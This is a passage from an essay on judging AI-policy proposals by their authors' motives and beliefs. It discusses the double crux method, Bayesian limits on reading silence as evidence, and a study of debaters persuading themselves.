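Authors can also say what kind of text they are writing. The playbook for the imaginary company Magma, published by Redwood Research, has a notice describing it as an informal summary of a worldview, not a polished recommendation. Such a notice is easy to add, but it at least lets readers know how the author wants them to take the text.

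The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning, developed double crux, a technique that uses a conversation instead of a text. Two people who disagree first state their disagreement precisely enough for evidence to bear on it. Each then looks for beliefs that, if false, would change their own mind about the original question. They compare these beliefs until they find one that they disagree about and that would change the mind of whichever person is wrong about it. They then investigate that belief instead of the original question.

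A MIRI researcher and a supporter of deterrence who tried this might start with whether one country could detect a secret superintelligence project in another. If the answer were no, the MIRI researcher would lose confidence in a treaty, but the other would also lose confidence in deterrence, because nobody can threaten a project they don't know about. Detection matters to both plans, so it doesn't explain why the two disagree.

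They might then discuss how far AI can advance safely. If changing their minds about that would change each one's position on the limits to training, they have found a double crux. They would have learned this in an afternoon, while a reader comparing their published plans might spend weeks on the feasibility of treaties.

Sabien calls his account of the method "more of a folk recipe" than a finished one. The method works much better in private. If the two people talk on a stage, or expect somebody to publish the transcript, they again have every reason to tailor what they say to an audience. The two might also agree on a crux but not on what would settle it, for instance if one trusts forecasts and the other trusts only historical precedent.

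### Objections to reading for motives

An author's audience and interests are relevant to what she believes, so a reader trying to work out her beliefs can consider them. Some people will object that this is ad hominem, and it would be if he used them to judge her argument, for example by concluding that treaties work because someone who doubts them has investments in AI.

An advocate's interests also matter when she asks readers to take her word for something. CeSIA's head, whose post recommends work that the think tank does, calls this "either a conflict of interest or two years of data" and tells readers to discount the post accordingly. Readers should discount what it says about private meetings with officials, which they can't check. They have much less reason to discount the claim that 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, because they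 can look up the source, Corporate Europe Observatory.

The objection does identify a real temptation, since most people look for hidden motives only in plans they dislike. A reader who discounts Aschenbrenner's optimism because of his fund should also discount warnings from a charity that raises money from worried donors. Neither financial interest shows that the author is insincere.

A more serious objection is that this kind of reading can explain away any text. A reader can say that an author who leaves out extinction is hiding her fear, and that one who mentions it is trying to scare people. Someone who reasons like this is no longer using the text as evidence, because if silence lowers the probability that an author is worried, a mention has to raise it.

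In the earlier example, Hall, the invented economist, would stay silent about loss of control with probability 0.5 if it worried her and 0.9 if it didn't. A reader who starts with a 0.5 probability that she is worried should expect silence with probability 0.7, and silence would lower his estimate to 0.36. A mention has probability 0.3 and would raise it to 0.83. Weighted by how likely they are, the two results average 0.5, so he can't expect in advance to lower his estimate on average. If he would lower it whether or not she mentions loss of control, he has made a mistake.

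The method can also clear an author of suspicion, as it did with Kokotajlo's choice of 2027 and MIRI's demand for a halt.

A plan's arguments are sound or unsound regardless of who wrote them, so an official deciding whether inspectors could find hidden chips should study the inspection scheme and ignore the biographies. But an argument can be sound without being the author's reason for supporting the plan. If the committee proved to Hall that licences do nothing to stop spies, it would refute what she wrote, but she would still want licences because of the risk of extinction. Anyone who hopes to change an author's mind, or to compromise with her, has to find out what she actually believes.

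Judging a plan's arguments also doesn't reveal the ones its author left out. An official can find every argument in the plan convincing and still make a bad decision if the author omitted the best argument on the other side.

### Authors who persuade themselves

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) found that arguing for a position can change what the arguer believes. Reading for motives assumes instead that an author already has a belief and then decides how much of it to publish.

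They ran experiments at four international debating competitions, two in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. Their 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued about 19 motions. Organisers assigned each team at random to argue for or against the motion and gave it 15 minutes to prepare. Any average difference in belief between the two sides therefore came from the assignment.

The researchers questioned the debaters just before and after each debate. They asked how likely certain factual statements were to be true, choosing statements that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. They also asked how likely the side in favour was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms,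 and had debaters divide up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

| Measure | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts (0 to 100) | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that the side in favour would win elsewhere (0 to 100) | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online events only) |
| Donations (nine steps) | 0.1 steps, not statistically significant | 0.2 steps |

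Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not reliably close the gap, even though debaters could list more of those arguments afterwards. The next day, the effect on factual beliefs was still about 80 percent as large as it had been after the debate. Experienced debaters showed less than half as large an effect on factual beliefs as the others, but their effect on confidence was no smaller. At the online events, raising the prize for accuracy from 5 euros to 50 produced no clear improvement.

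Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to debaters looking mostly for arguments on their own side as they prepared, and then not allowing for how one-sided their search had been. An author who spends a year on a plan probably does the same, with much more time to find arguments.

The effects were small. If both sides moved equally, as the researchers think, an assignment shifted the average debater's factual beliefs by about 3.6 points, which would not turn a sceptic into a believer. The average effect was about a fifth of what earlier laboratory studies had found. But debaters spend 15 minutes preparing and switch sides between rounds, while Aschenbrenner and MIRI have argued for the same conclusions for years. The experiments can't show how such long advocacy affects people's beliefs. Most people who write plans also choose their side, so they probably already believed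 much of their argument before they started writing.

The result means that Hall, after writing several drafts that reframe her proposal around foreign spies, may come to think espionage is a more serious problem than she did at first. If the committee then asks whether spies are a major reason for her proposal, she can truthfully say yes.

The question about other rooms, where debaters predict which side will persuade people they aren't talking to, is the closest to a judgement of political feasibility. Experience didn't help debaters answer it. Campaigners who have argued for a treaty for years may therefore overestimate its chances, and people who have told officials for years that treaties are hopeless may underestimate them.

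An author's beliefs are real even if she acquired them by persuading herself. If Hall would now drop her proposal on learning that spies were harmless, espionage has become a crux for her. But her sincerity is weaker evidence that espionage is a serious problem, because she might have reached the same view by practising her pitch.

It also affects which outside evidence a reader should look for. A private letter from an author's fifth year of campaigning may show what she believes by then, but not what she thought before she started campaigning. Kokotajlo's 2022 forecast is useful because he made it about a year before he began writing *AI 2027*.
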